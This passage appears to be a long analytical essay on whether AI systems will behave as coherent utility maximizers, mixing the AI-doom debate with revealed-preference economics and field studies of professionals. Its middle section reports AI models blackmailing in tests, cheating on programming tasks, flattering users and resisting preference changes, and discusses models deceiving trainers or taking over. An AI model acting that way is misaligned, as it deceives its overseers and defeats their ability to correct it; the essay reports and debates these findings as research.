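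On the selection reading, training can make an AI coherent whether or not the AI wants to be. One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested thinking about agents "that are very capable and survive selection processes we put them under" instead of rational agents. Alchian made a similar argument about firms, and the same limits apply. If training never includes a trader who offers A for B and then B for A−, it doesn't directly shape how the AI would respond to one. This is the most promising of the four readings because developers can examine what their training rewards, but it supports coherence only in the kinds of situation that training covers.

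### The charge that nobody can refute the case for doom

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, objected to the whole case for catastrophe. They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose central thesis is that current training methods give AI strange goals nobody intended, and that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone in pursuing them. Their objection therefore applies more to the later premises, about what AI wants and what it will do to get it, than to the claim about expected utility.

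Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory of how training shapes AI should make predictions about today's systems as well as future ones, and that if it makes none about today's, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence from an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendly behavior is weak evidence about its goals, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could explain away any behavior this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't believe that without specific evidence.

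The supplement to the book cites evidence from existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognizably human vices and so count against the idea of alien goals. They also write that the theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill people, which we rarely if ever do. This weakens the charge in their title, because a theory that predicts something we don't observe is falsifiable. Their main complaint is that the theory's defenders reinterpret it whenever the evidence goes against them.

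A commenter under Raemon's post gave an example of this. In a 2024 experiment, the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, which the supplement presents as behavior people had predicted for years. Later research found that equally capable models often did not resist, which suggests that capability alone doesn't produce the resistance. The commenter objected that MIRI's supporters count results that fit the theory but dismiss contrary ones as coming from models too limited to matter.

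*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay, grants that the arguments are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but says this doesn't make them wrong. That is true, but it isn't a reason to believe them. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* made a better case. One argued that some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems. If a person can work out how a model could deceive its trainers, we have reason to worry that future models could too, even if current ones can't. Another pointed out that the danger doesn't depend on alien goals, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals could be disastrous. If so, showing that an AI's vices are human doesn't show that it is safe.

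Building on these replies, the best answer to the charge is that people can separately check many premises of the argument for catastrophe, even though nobody can safely test its conclusion by giving a superintelligent AI a real chance to take over. Thornley checked one premise by reading theorems, and researchers can check others by studying what training rewards. Optimists can't safely run the final test either. Barnett and colleagues cite the improvement in control from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but extending that trend to superintelligence also requires an untested premise. This answer justifies taking the risk seriously but not being nearly certain of catastrophe, because the conclusion of a long argument can't be more certain than its weakest premise.

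Defenders of the claim can also say in advance what evidence would count against it. One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that language models had not yet shown the long-term goals the theory predicts because they could complete tasks of only about two hours on average, while most long-term goals take months of planning. This explanation can be tested, unlike the reply that current models are simply too limited. It would be wrong if AI systems came to manage projects that last for months and still showed no such goals.

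## Does the claim that an agent maximizes utility rule anything out?

Critics of the coherence argument sometimes say that "maximizes utility" is an empty description. If utility can attach to anything, including an agent's own movements, then every sequence of actions maximizes some utility function. The proof takes two lines:

Let U = 1 for the sequence of actions the agent actually takes, and U = 0 for every other sequence.

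No sequence scores higher than 1, so the agent has maximized U.

Suppose a robot moves its arm left or right once a minute for 20 minutes. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of moves, and each maximizes a utility function of this kind. If we know only that the robot maximizes *some* utility function, we can't rule out any sequence. The function also can't help us predict the next move, because we have to see the move before we can write it into U.

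Economists faced the same problem with shoppers. They limited what utility may depend on, then worked out which purchases no utility maximizer could make.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) traces this approach to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 that economists could study rational choice using only what they can observe. Economists infer an agent's "revealed preferences" from what it chose when it could have afforded something else. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less, she reveals that she strictly prefers A, assuming more is better, because she could have bought B and something extra.

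It takes at least two purchases to contradict the claim that a shopper maximizes utility. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. A shopper buys one apple and four bananas in the first week, then four apples and one banana in the second.

| | Week 1, prices (1, 2) | Week 2, prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of (1, 4) | $9 (she buys it) | $6 |
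| Cost of (4, 1) | $6 | $9 (she buys it) |

In week 1 she reveals that she strictly prefers (1, 4) to (4, 1), and in week 2 she reveals the opposite. No utility function that depends only on the amounts of fruit, with more always better, fits both purchases.

Choices can also conflict across a chain of purchases, as when a shopper reveals that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts in chains of any length. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket x to basket y, x must have cost at least as much as y when the shopper bought y. Otherwise she passed up a cheaper basket that she had revealed to be at least as good.

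In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if they could all come from maximizing one utility function for which more is better. As Andrews explains, there is an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Let pₜ be the prices at purchase t and xₜ the basket. We need a number uₜ for the utility of each basket and a positive number λₜ for the utility of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

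uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ).

In words, another basket can't be better than the one she bought by more than its extra cost was worth to her. For the two fruit baskets, the condition gives

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁(6 − 9) = −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂(6 − 9) = −3λ₂.

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Without the premise that more is better, no purchases could contradict the claim, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything and still be maximizing. Afriat's theorem also shows that some assumptions about utility add nothing testable. One is concavity, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. If a set of purchases of this kind fits some utility function for which more is better, it also fits one that is concave as well, so it cannot refute concavity without also refuting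 maximization.

### Measuring a violation

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and a shopper who once wasted a few cents fails just as surely as one who wastes a third of her money. Afriat therefore proposed a score, now called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). To calculate it, we multiply every budget by a fraction e and count a basket as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. This removes some of the revealed preferences. The CCEI is the largest e, from 0 to 1, at which no violation remains. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of such values.)

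For the fruit shopper, e = 0.9 leaves a budget of $8.10, which is still more than the $6 the other basket would have cost. The conflict disappears only when the budget falls to $6, so her CCEI is 6/9, or two thirds.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) instead proposes measuring the money a trader could extract from the shopper. The trader buys (1, 4) for $6 at the second week's prices and sells it to her for $9 at the first week's. He also buys (4, 1) for $6 at the first week's prices and sells it to her for $9 at the second week's. The money pump index is his $6 profit divided by the $18 she spends, or one third.

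The two measures agree here but can differ widely. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, scaled up to round numbers, a shopper makes three purchases that cost $100, $100 and $1,000 and form a circle. Each time, she could have bought the next basket in the circle instead. The first two times, that basket would have cost the same as the one she chose, and the third time it would have cost $10. Even a tiny cut in her budgets would put the equally priced baskets out of reach and break the circle, so her CCEI is 1, a perfect score. But the trader could take $990 of the $1,200 she spent.

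Andrews proves that, under mild conditions, exact ties like these almost never happen if the tester draws prices at random. With near-ties, the score can still be close to 1 even when the loss is large.

### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each subject divided points between two accounts 25 times. The computer drew a new budget line for each round, which usually made points in one account cheaper than points in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random and paid the subject €0.25 for each point in that account.

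The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a subject's violations. Older subjects scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and low-income subjects scored 3.3 points lower than high-income ones. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, students and staff averaged 0.954, although they faced 50 budget lines and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

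The score seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. When the person who managed a household's money scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth on average. This difference changed little when Choi and colleagues allowed for other measures of income, attitudes and beliefs. If low scores came only from random slips with a computer mouse, they would be unlikely to predict wealth. The correlation doesn't prove, though, that consistency makes people richer.

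These results are not evidence for the VNM axioms, because a person can satisfy GARP without maximizing expected utility. She can even satisfy it while passing up money. A subject who put every point into the first account in all 25 rounds would have a CCEI of 1, since her choices maximize the number of points in that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever points in the first account cost more, she could have had an equal chance of a larger payment by putting every point into the second.

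To catch mistakes like this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each subject's choices, with the two accounts swapped. Suppose a subject buys (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). This choice alone can't violate GARP, but together with its mirror image, (4, 1) at prices (2, 1), it produces the same violation as the fruit shopper's choices. With the mirror images included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The subjects' choices were the same, but the test now required a utility function to treat two equally likely accounts alike, which ruled out more behavior.

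### Would random shoppers fail?

A high score means little if someone choosing at random would probably get one too. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking how often simulated random shoppers violate GARP on the same budgets.

The fruit example is a weak test by this standard. Suppose a shopper is equally likely to pick any point on each budget line, as in Becker's model, and can buy fractions of a fruit. She violates GARP only if she buys fewer than three apples in week 1 and fewer than three bananas in week 2. The chance of each is one third, so she fails the test one time in nine. If only her income had changed between the two weeks, she could not have failed as long as she spent all her money. The 25 rounds in the Dutch experiment give 300 pairs of choices to compare, with prices that vary widely, so a random chooser is much less likely to pass.

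Echenique and colleagues tested GARP on two years of grocery checkout records, from 1991 to 1993, for 494 households in a Midwestern city. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the typical violation was small. A trader exploiting it could have extracted about 6% of the spending involved, or $12.80 from an average monthly food bill of $213.

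Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the data could explain the violations. The records gave the shelf price, but some customers had used coupons. When the researchers allowed for price errors about as large as the coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis of utility maximization for any household. They acknowledge that their test rejects the hypothesis too rarely, which weakens this evidence for utility maximization.

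When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. This is probably because each simulated household spread its money over every brand, so its baskets stayed much alike, while real families buy a few brands and switch between them. The researchers see the result as a flaw in Bronars's benchmark, because random behavior can come very close to rational behavior and there is no agreed model of an irrational shopper. They may be right, but the result also means that the small losses in their data can't show that the real families were maximizing utility, since simulated shoppers with no preferences would have lost even less.

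### When is an option the same option?

These tests all assume that a basket of fruit is the same option whenever the shopper is offered it. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that the same item can be a different option on another menu. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take an equally good one if there are two. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are just "an apple" and "no apple", but consistent if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate option.

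People can also learn something from the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the extra option. Sen concluded that we can't tell from choices alone whether they are consistent, and that we also need to know what the person is trying to do.

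His examples are convincing, but if the remedy is to make the whole menu part of each option, choices from different menus can never conflict, because no option appears on two menus. "An apple from a bowl of two" and "an apple from a bowl of one" become different options, and a preference for one has no bearing on the other.

Lawrence Boland had defended Friedman's essay as instrumentalist, and he went further in his 1981 paper *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*. According to Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), who criticized his defense, he was responding to several kinds of critic, including Austrian economists and Herbert Simon. Boland took the hypothesis to claim that every decision-maker maximizes *something* or other. Nobody can verify this, because it covers everyone, or refute it, because a person who doesn't maximize profit or pleasure might still maximize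 something else. Boland thought the claim might be false, and so wasn't true by definition, but that we could never find out.

He was right about the claim as he stated it. Afriat's theorem concerns a narrower claim, that a person maximizes one unchanging function of the goods she buys, and the fruit shopper's two purchases refute it. Someone could reply that her nephew, who loves bananas, was staying with her in week 1. That reply keeps the idea that she maximizes something, but it replaces the original hypothesis with a new one.

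| What utility may depend on | Could a maximizer have made both purchases? | Could later purchases conflict with these? |
|---|---|---|
| The amounts of fruit, with more always better | No | They already conflict |
| The amounts of fruit and whether the nephew is visiting | Yes | Yes, if she buys inconsistently during his visits |
| Everything, including the date and her own actions | Yes | No |

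The hypothesis about the nephew can be tested, because it predicts what she will buy the next time he comes. Echenique and colleagues tested a similar explanation, that families' purchases look inconsistent over the year because they want more ice cream in summer. If that were true, a trader should be able to extract more money from the differences between summer and winter purchases than from those between two cooler seasons. The trader could extract 1.52% of spending between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring, so changing tastes for ice cream don't seem to explain the inconsistencies.

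An economist therefore has to decide which row of the table to defend before looking at the purchases. If she moves down a row each time the data contradict her claim, she ends up with a claim that nothing could refute, like Mises's action axiom.

### The same dispute about AI

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the coherence argument is empty, using a version of the two-line proof. An agent's policy is the full list of what it would do after every possible history. Shah's utility function gives the agent 1 point whenever it follows its policy and 0 whenever it doesn't, so the agent maximizes this function whatever its policy is.

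One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Another is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both count as expected-utility maximizers, and nobody can exploit them, because they want nothing that a trader could take. Yet neither seems to have goals in the ordinary sense. Shah adds that such an agent might even be intelligent, because part of it could predict the world very accurately without affecting what it does. He agrees that people wouldn't build a machine like this, but the theorems don't rule it out.

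This matters for AI risk because the usual warnings concern goals. Omohundro's argument that AI will protect itself and gather resources assumes that the AI has goals it tries to accomplish. Another common warning is that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster. Shah points out that this depends on the kind of function. If a function assigns 1 or 0 to each possible history of the world, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong but the result isn't catastrophic.

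Shah expected that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue goals, since the function would have to be fairly simple. He did not claim that advanced AI will lack goals, and he treated whether people are likely to build goal-directed AI as a separate question. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on the same forum, accepts that his reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

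Defenders of the coherence argument reply, much as the economists do, that coherence theorems presuppose resources, such as money or energy, which an agent either wants or can exchange for what it wants. Once we specify the resources, some behavior is wasteful. A bacterium that burns energy swimming in a circle and finds no food has wasted that energy, even though we could invent a utility function that rewards swimming in circles. Yudkowsky's Alice, who traded fruit until she had three fewer apples and had gained nothing in return, made a mistake only if she wants fruit and doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake. The premise that more is better plays the same role in Afriat's theorem.

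Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes behavior that an observer could rationalize from behavior that is actually coherent. For example, an observer could say that the academic who paid $60 to get back her own contract wanted to make three trades and end up where she started. But if what she cares about is her title and her pay, the trades left her $60 worse off, however an observer explains them.

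These replies make the claim rule something out, but only by adding the premise that Shah said was missing. Someone still has to show that an AI cares about money, energy or some other feature of the world, and not only about how it acts. Shah agrees that the VNM theorem is more interesting if outcomes are states of the world at a given moment, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function will be limited to such states. These states also leave out things that people care about, such as whether the AI broke a promise along the way.

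One defender has argued that training supplies the missing premise. If developers grade an AI by its results, such as whether the program it wrote passes a set of tests, then training will penalize an AI that goes around in circles. The argument is good for AI trained this way, but it would be much weaker if developers graded an AI's conduct as heavily as its results.

A utility function that depends on an agent's actions as well as their outcomes can still rule out behavior. Suppose a company says that its trading system maximizes profit minus $1 million for every lie the system tells. If that is true, the system will not lie to gain $10,000, and it will not turn down an honest profit of $10,000 when nothing else is at stake. An outsider could test both predictions. The trivial function rules out nothing because its author fills it in after seeing what the agent does.

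Andrews's proposal for testing language models shows what it takes to fix the options in advance. The tester assigns the model one role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing someone else. The tester also words the same choice in several ways, and Andrews counts conflicting answers as a violation. A defender of the model could argue, in the spirit of Sen, that rewording the question changes the options, but the rule is reasonable for someone who wants advice that doesn't depend on phrasing.

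Researchers already give GARP tests to language models, and Andrews suggests that developers could use the gap between a model's CCEI and 1 as a penalty in training. If they closed the gap, the model's choices in those tests would fit some utility function, but that function could be a terrible one. A purchasing system that spent a hospital's whole budget on marble floors, whatever the prices, would score 1, like a subject who puts every point into the same account. A system that bought medicine and bandages in slightly inconsistent amounts would score lower, even though it would help patients far more.

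## Do stakes, practice and competition produce maximizing behavior?

Many experiments that count against the rational-agent model used students or online subjects, and some used imaginary money. Defenders of the model reply that people choose better when the stakes are high, when they make the same choice often and soon see the result, and when rivals profit from their errors. They expect departures from the model to fade among professionals. Behavioral economists expect many departures to persist, because experts also have limited attention and can practice a bad habit for years.

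Economists have tested these predictions in places where they can work out the best choice and compare it with what professionals did.

### Penalty kicks

In soccer, a penalty kick is a shot from 12 yards with only the goalkeeper defending. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to pick a side before he can see where it is going. A kicker who always shot to the same side would make the goalkeeper's choice easy, so both players need to be unpredictable. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player should mix his choices so that his opponent does equally well with either option.

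Palacios-Huerta (2003) tested this in *Professionals Play Minimax*, using 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. A right-footed kicker's natural side is the goalkeeper's right. The few shots down the middle count here as shots to the natural side.

| Chance of scoring | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's natural side |
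|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker shoots to natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Let g be the chance that the goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side. The kicker does equally well on both sides if

58.3g + 95.0(1 − g) = 92.9g + 69.9(1 − g),

which gives g ≈ 0.42. The same calculation for the kicker gives a 38.5% chance of shooting to the weaker side. In the matches, goalkeepers dived to that side 42.3% of the time and kickers shot there 40.0% of the time. With the predicted mixture, a kicker scores about 80% of the time. If he always shot to his natural side and goalkeepers caught on, he would score only 70%.

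Under the theory, each kicker should also score equally often on both sides, and his last shot should not help anyone predict his next one. Palacios-Huerta tested this on 42 players who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. Three failed the test of equal success at the 5% level, and about two would be expected to fail by chance. The players' choices also showed no pattern over time, although people who try to act randomly usually switch too often.

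Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues in a 2002 paper. Most of the kickers had taken five or fewer, so the researchers tested predictions about players as a group. One was that kickers would shoot down the middle more often than goalkeepers would stay there. Kickers shot down the middle 17% of the time, and goalkeepers stayed there 2% of the time.

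These tests can miss moderate errors. One of Palacios-Huerta's kickers scored 90% of the time on one side and 75% on the other but still passed, because he had taken only 30 penalties. In 2009 Kenneth Kovash and Levitt used much larger samples of more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched too often. Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more of its 162 games a year. So professionals in these sports come close to playing as the theory predicts, but they still make systematic errors.

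Amateurs may come close too. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) had junior players take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents. The results were consistent with the theory, with the least experienced goalkeepers as a partial exception. If this holds up, people can play a game this simple well without professional pay or a professional career.

Penalties are also an easy case for the model because they have only two outcomes, a goal or no goal. A player who wants to win only has to prefer a higher chance of success to a lower one. Someone who violates the independence axiom in the Allais problems would have the same preference, so taking penalties well is not evidence for that axiom.

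### Card traders

Loss aversion makes people reluctant to part with things they own, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. The economist John List looked for it at a sports memorabilia show. In a study published in 2003, he gave each of 148 people one of two items of similar value and then offered to swap it for the other. Since he assigned the items at random, about half the subjects should have preferred the other one and agreed to swap.

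| | Share who swapped |
|---|---|
| Professional dealers | 45% |
| Other visitors who traded at least six times a month | 47% |
| Other visitors who traded less often | 7% |

People who feel little attachment to their belongings may be more likely to become traders, so the comparison doesn't prove that trading changed anyone. List (2011), *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, addressed this by giving people trading experience as part of the experiment, and concluded that experience alone can remove the endowment effect. PsyPost describes a later experiment by List, Ali Hortaçsu and others, who paid inexperienced people to trade on eBay for two months. The endowment effect became weaker, and the subjects' brain activity when selling came to look more like that of experienced traders.

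The items were not very valuable, so practice can weaken this departure from maximizing behavior even when stakes are low. But it seems to take a lot of practice, and researchers know less about what traders learn from it. Traders may learn that they rarely regret a swap, or they may start to think of their belongings as stock.

### Fourth down in professional football

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more, and if it fails, the other team takes over where the ball lies. Most teams therefore kick on fourth down, either punting the ball far down the field to their opponents or trying a field goal, which is worth three points. The alternative is to "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards.

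Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used this choice to test whether competition makes firms maximize. He wrote that the case for this claim rests "much more on logical argument than empirical evidence". Football seemed likely to fit the model because coaches in the National Football League (NFL) earned about $3 million a year on average, more than 20% of them lost or left their jobs each year, and every team could watch what the others did.

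A coach's decision affects who has the ball next as well as the immediate score. Romer handled this with dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that may follow it:

value of a situation = average of (net points scored before the next situation + value of the next situation).

If the other team has the ball in the next situation, the last term is the negative of that situation's value to the other team. Romer estimated these values from the first quarters of 732 games played between 1998 and 2000. He left out later quarters because a team that is behind near the end may sensibly take risks that would be foolish at the start.

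Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from its opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed. It scores three points, but the other team then receives a kickoff, which is worth about 0.6 points to it, so the net value is 2.4. A touchdown is worth about 6.4 points after the same adjustment, and teams manage one about three times in seven. If the attempt fails, the opponents have to start two yards from their own goal line, a position so poor that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. The value of trying for a touchdown is therefore

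(3/7) × 6.4 + (4/7) × 1.5 ≈ 3.6.

Going for it is better when the chance of a touchdown is above roughly 18%. Romer estimated that going for it raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this situation nine times and kicked every time.

| Better choice on average, by Romer's estimates | Fourth downs | Times teams chose the other option |
|---|---|---|
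| Kick | 1,604 | 9 |
| Go for it | 1,068 | 959 |

Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances from third-down plays. Aaron Schatz, the editor of a football statistics site, told Scientific American that defenses would play very differently against a team that often went for it. That could shrink the gains from going for it, but on the two-yard line defenses would have to cut the success rate from about 43% to below 18% before kicking became the better choice.

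Another explanation is that coaches care about something besides the final result. Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006) quotes Romer's suggestion that they may dislike risking their chance of winning during the game. A failed gamble early in a game would then upset them more than a successful one would please them. Coaches may also expect more blame for losing after an unusual decision than after a normal one. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) examined twelve more seasons, from 2002 to 2013, and again found that coaches departed from the choices that would maximize points or wins. It also found strong signs that attitudes to risk were part of the reason.

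Such a coach may be maximizing his own utility, but the prediction about firms still fails. If competition worked as Friedman described, owners would replace him with a coach who won more games.

Teams eventually began going for it on fourth down much more often, from about 2018, after many had hired analysts who could calculate the odds. But Virgil Carter, a former NFL quarterback, and Robert Machol had concluded in 1978 that teams were too cautious near the opponent's goal. Teams took about forty years to act on this advice, even though they hire in one of the most competitive labor markets in the world.

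### One price in every store

A supermarket chain has a much larger problem to solve, with thousands of products in many different neighborhoods. The best price for a product depends on its cost and on how much its sales fall when the price goes up. If η is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%, and η stays the same at every price, then

best price = marginal cost × η/(1 + η).

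DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, estimated η for 9,415 American food stores, using sales records from 2006 to 2014. Within a typical chain, η was −2.81 at a store with fairly price-sensitive customers and −2.22 at one with less sensitive customers. For an item that costs the chain $1, the most profitable prices are then $1.55 and $1.82, a gap of 17%, but the actual gap averaged 0.4%.

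DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16.1 million a year this way, or 1.6% of its revenue. Grocery margins are thin, so this comes to about 12% of profit on their assumptions about costs. They also followed 114 stores that moved from one chain to another. The stores' customers stayed much the same, but after each takeover the stores quickly switched to the new owner's prices.

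The model predicts price differences between chains much better than differences within them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured how strongly prices respond to differences in demand, on a scale where 1 is the response the model predicts and 0 is no response. The response was 0.83 between chains and 0.09 between stores in the same chain. An economist could therefore rely on the model to predict whether a chain with richer customers would charge more, but would do better to assume that a chain won't raise prices in its richer neighborhoods.

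The lost-profit figure depends on estimates of how customers respond to week-to-week price changes, and they might respond differently to permanent ones. The takeovers offered a check because they changed many prices permanently. Customers reacted somewhat less strongly to these changes, but the stores whose customers were most sensitive to week-to-week changes generally had the customers most sensitive to permanent ones too.

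Chains may also have good reasons for charging the same price everywhere. Customers might resent learning that they pay more than people across town, and a chain that commits to a single price may avoid local price wars. Managers may also find it hard to learn from noisy sales data how sensitive each store's customers are to price. In interviews with DellaVigna and Gentzkow, managers and consultants most often mentioned concern for the brand and managerial inertia. The two economists suspect that inertia matters more. One consultant said that when better information systems arrived in the 1990s, firms had to choose between varying prices across stores and improving the timing and depth of their discounts, and they chose the discounts.

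Other firms optimize one thing and neglect another. DellaVigna and Gentzkow mention car rental companies that don't charge less for cars with high mileage, and baseball teams that ignored a useful statistic, how often a batter reaches base.

### Weaving firms in India

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran a randomized trial to look for neglected profits at 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Consultants spent a month assessing 20 of the firms' plants, then four more months in 14 of them helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking yarn. The other six plants received only the assessment.

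Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other six. Bloom and colleagues estimated the gain in profit at about $300,000 a year per plant, and within three years the firms that received the help were opening more plants. Factories elsewhere had used the same practices for decades.

Many owners had never heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. An economist who assumed that profitable firms use well-known, profitable methods would have been wrong about these firms. The owners may still have maximized profit given what they knew, as a defender of the model can argue.

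Competition did little to correct the owners' mistakes. Tariffs protected them from foreign rivals. A well-run firm could not easily take business from its competitors and expand, because owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family. The number of male relatives available to run plants predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

Bloom and three colleagues revisited the plants about nine years after the trial and published their findings in 2020. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Alchian expected firms to copy successful rivals, but practices such as record-keeping are hard to copy because rivals rarely see them.

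### Electricity auctions in Texas

Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared large and small firms in the same market in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008). Power companies in Texas sold most of their electricity in advance by contract and the rest in an hourly auction. Each company submitted a schedule of how much it would supply at each price. The grid operator found the price at which total supply met demand and paid every company that price.

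Economists can rarely calculate the best bid in an auction, because it depends on what each bidder expects the others to do. In Texas, Hortaçsu and Puller had every firm's bids and could estimate each firm's costs from fuel prices and the efficiency of its plants. They subtracted the offers of a firm's rivals from total demand to find how much that firm could sell at each price, which economists call its residual demand.

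Let c be the cost of producing one more unit, Q the amount the firm produces and K the amount it has already sold at a fixed price. A higher auction price helps the firm only on the units beyond K. If it loses s units of sales for each $1 increase in price, its profit is highest when

p − c = (Q − K)/s.

Suppose a firm's costs are $30 a unit, it has already sold 200 units, and its residual demand is 1,000 − 10p, so s is 10. The best price is $55, at which it produces 450 units. It earns $25 on each of the 250 units beyond those already sold, or $6,250. If hot weather raises demand by 200 units at every price, the best price is $65, at which the firm should produce 550 units.

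The firm has to bid before it knows the weather, but it can submit one schedule that is best in both cases. It offers 200 units at $30 and 10 more units for each additional dollar. This works as long as surprises change residual demand by the same amount at every price. Under that condition, Hortaçsu and Puller could calculate the best schedule without knowing what the firm expected.

Large sellers came fairly close to this standard, but small ones required too large a price increase to supply more. If the firm in the example offered only 2 more units for each dollar increase in price, the price on a normal day would be about $72. The firm would produce 283 units and earn about $3,500 from the auction, 56% of what it could have earned. In the real market, the largest seller, Reliant, made roughly four-fifths of the profit available from the auction, while several small sellers made less than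 a tenth.

These firms all faced the same rules, the same hourly feedback and many of the same rivals, so those conditions don't explain the gap between them. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute it largely to the size of the payoffs. A skilled trader costs about the same whether a company has one plant or twenty, so a small seller might not earn enough from better bids to cover the salary. If so, a small firm may have been sensible not to spend more on bidding, even though its bids were poor.

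### Which conditions matter

| Case | Stakes | Feedback | Repetition | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | High | Immediate, on both options | Dozens per player, plus training | An opponent who gains from any error | Very close to the optimum |
| Card traders | Low | Quick | Several trades a month or more | Many traders | Departure fades with experience |
| Fourth downs | High | Immediate, but rarely on going for it | Several times a game | Very strong | Far from the optimum for decades |
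| Supermarkets | Millions of dollars a year | Weekly, but rarely on different prices across stores | Constant | Varies by neighborhood | Close between chains, far within them |
| Indian weavers | About $300,000 a year per plant | Slow, with poor records | Daily | Weak | Far from the optimum |
| Texas electricity | High for large firms, low for small ones | Hourly | Hourly | Same market for all | Large firms fairly close, small ones far |

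Football coaches and supermarket chains gave up wins and profits even though the stakes were high, and card traders improved when little was at stake. But the Texas auctions suggest that high stakes help when a firm can respond by acquiring skill, for example by hiring someone to work out the best bid.

Fast feedback and frequent repetition don't separate the successes from the failures either. A coach sees at once how each kick turns out, and a supermarket sees its sales every week, but they rarely see the result of the alternative. A penalty taker shoots to both sides and finds out how often he scores on each. A coach who always kicks near the goal line learns nothing about what would happen if he didn't, and a chain with the same price in every store can't compare the profits from different prices.

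Even useful feedback may not help people who don't look at it. In a 2014 paper, Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein reported that experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia paid little attention to the size of the pieces they planted, although size affected their yields. The farmers did not change their methods after trials on their own plots, but only after the researchers showed them a summary that pointed out the effect of size.

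Competition also corrects some errors more directly than others. A goalkeeper who notices a penalty kicker's habit can exploit it on the next shot, but a football coach's opponents can't directly exploit his preference for kicking. His caution puts him at a disadvantage only if other teams go for it and win more games, and for years almost none of them tried. As Winter pointed out, selection can't spread a rule nobody uses. Errors therefore seem most likely to disappear when a rival can exploit them directly or when people regularly try the alternatives.

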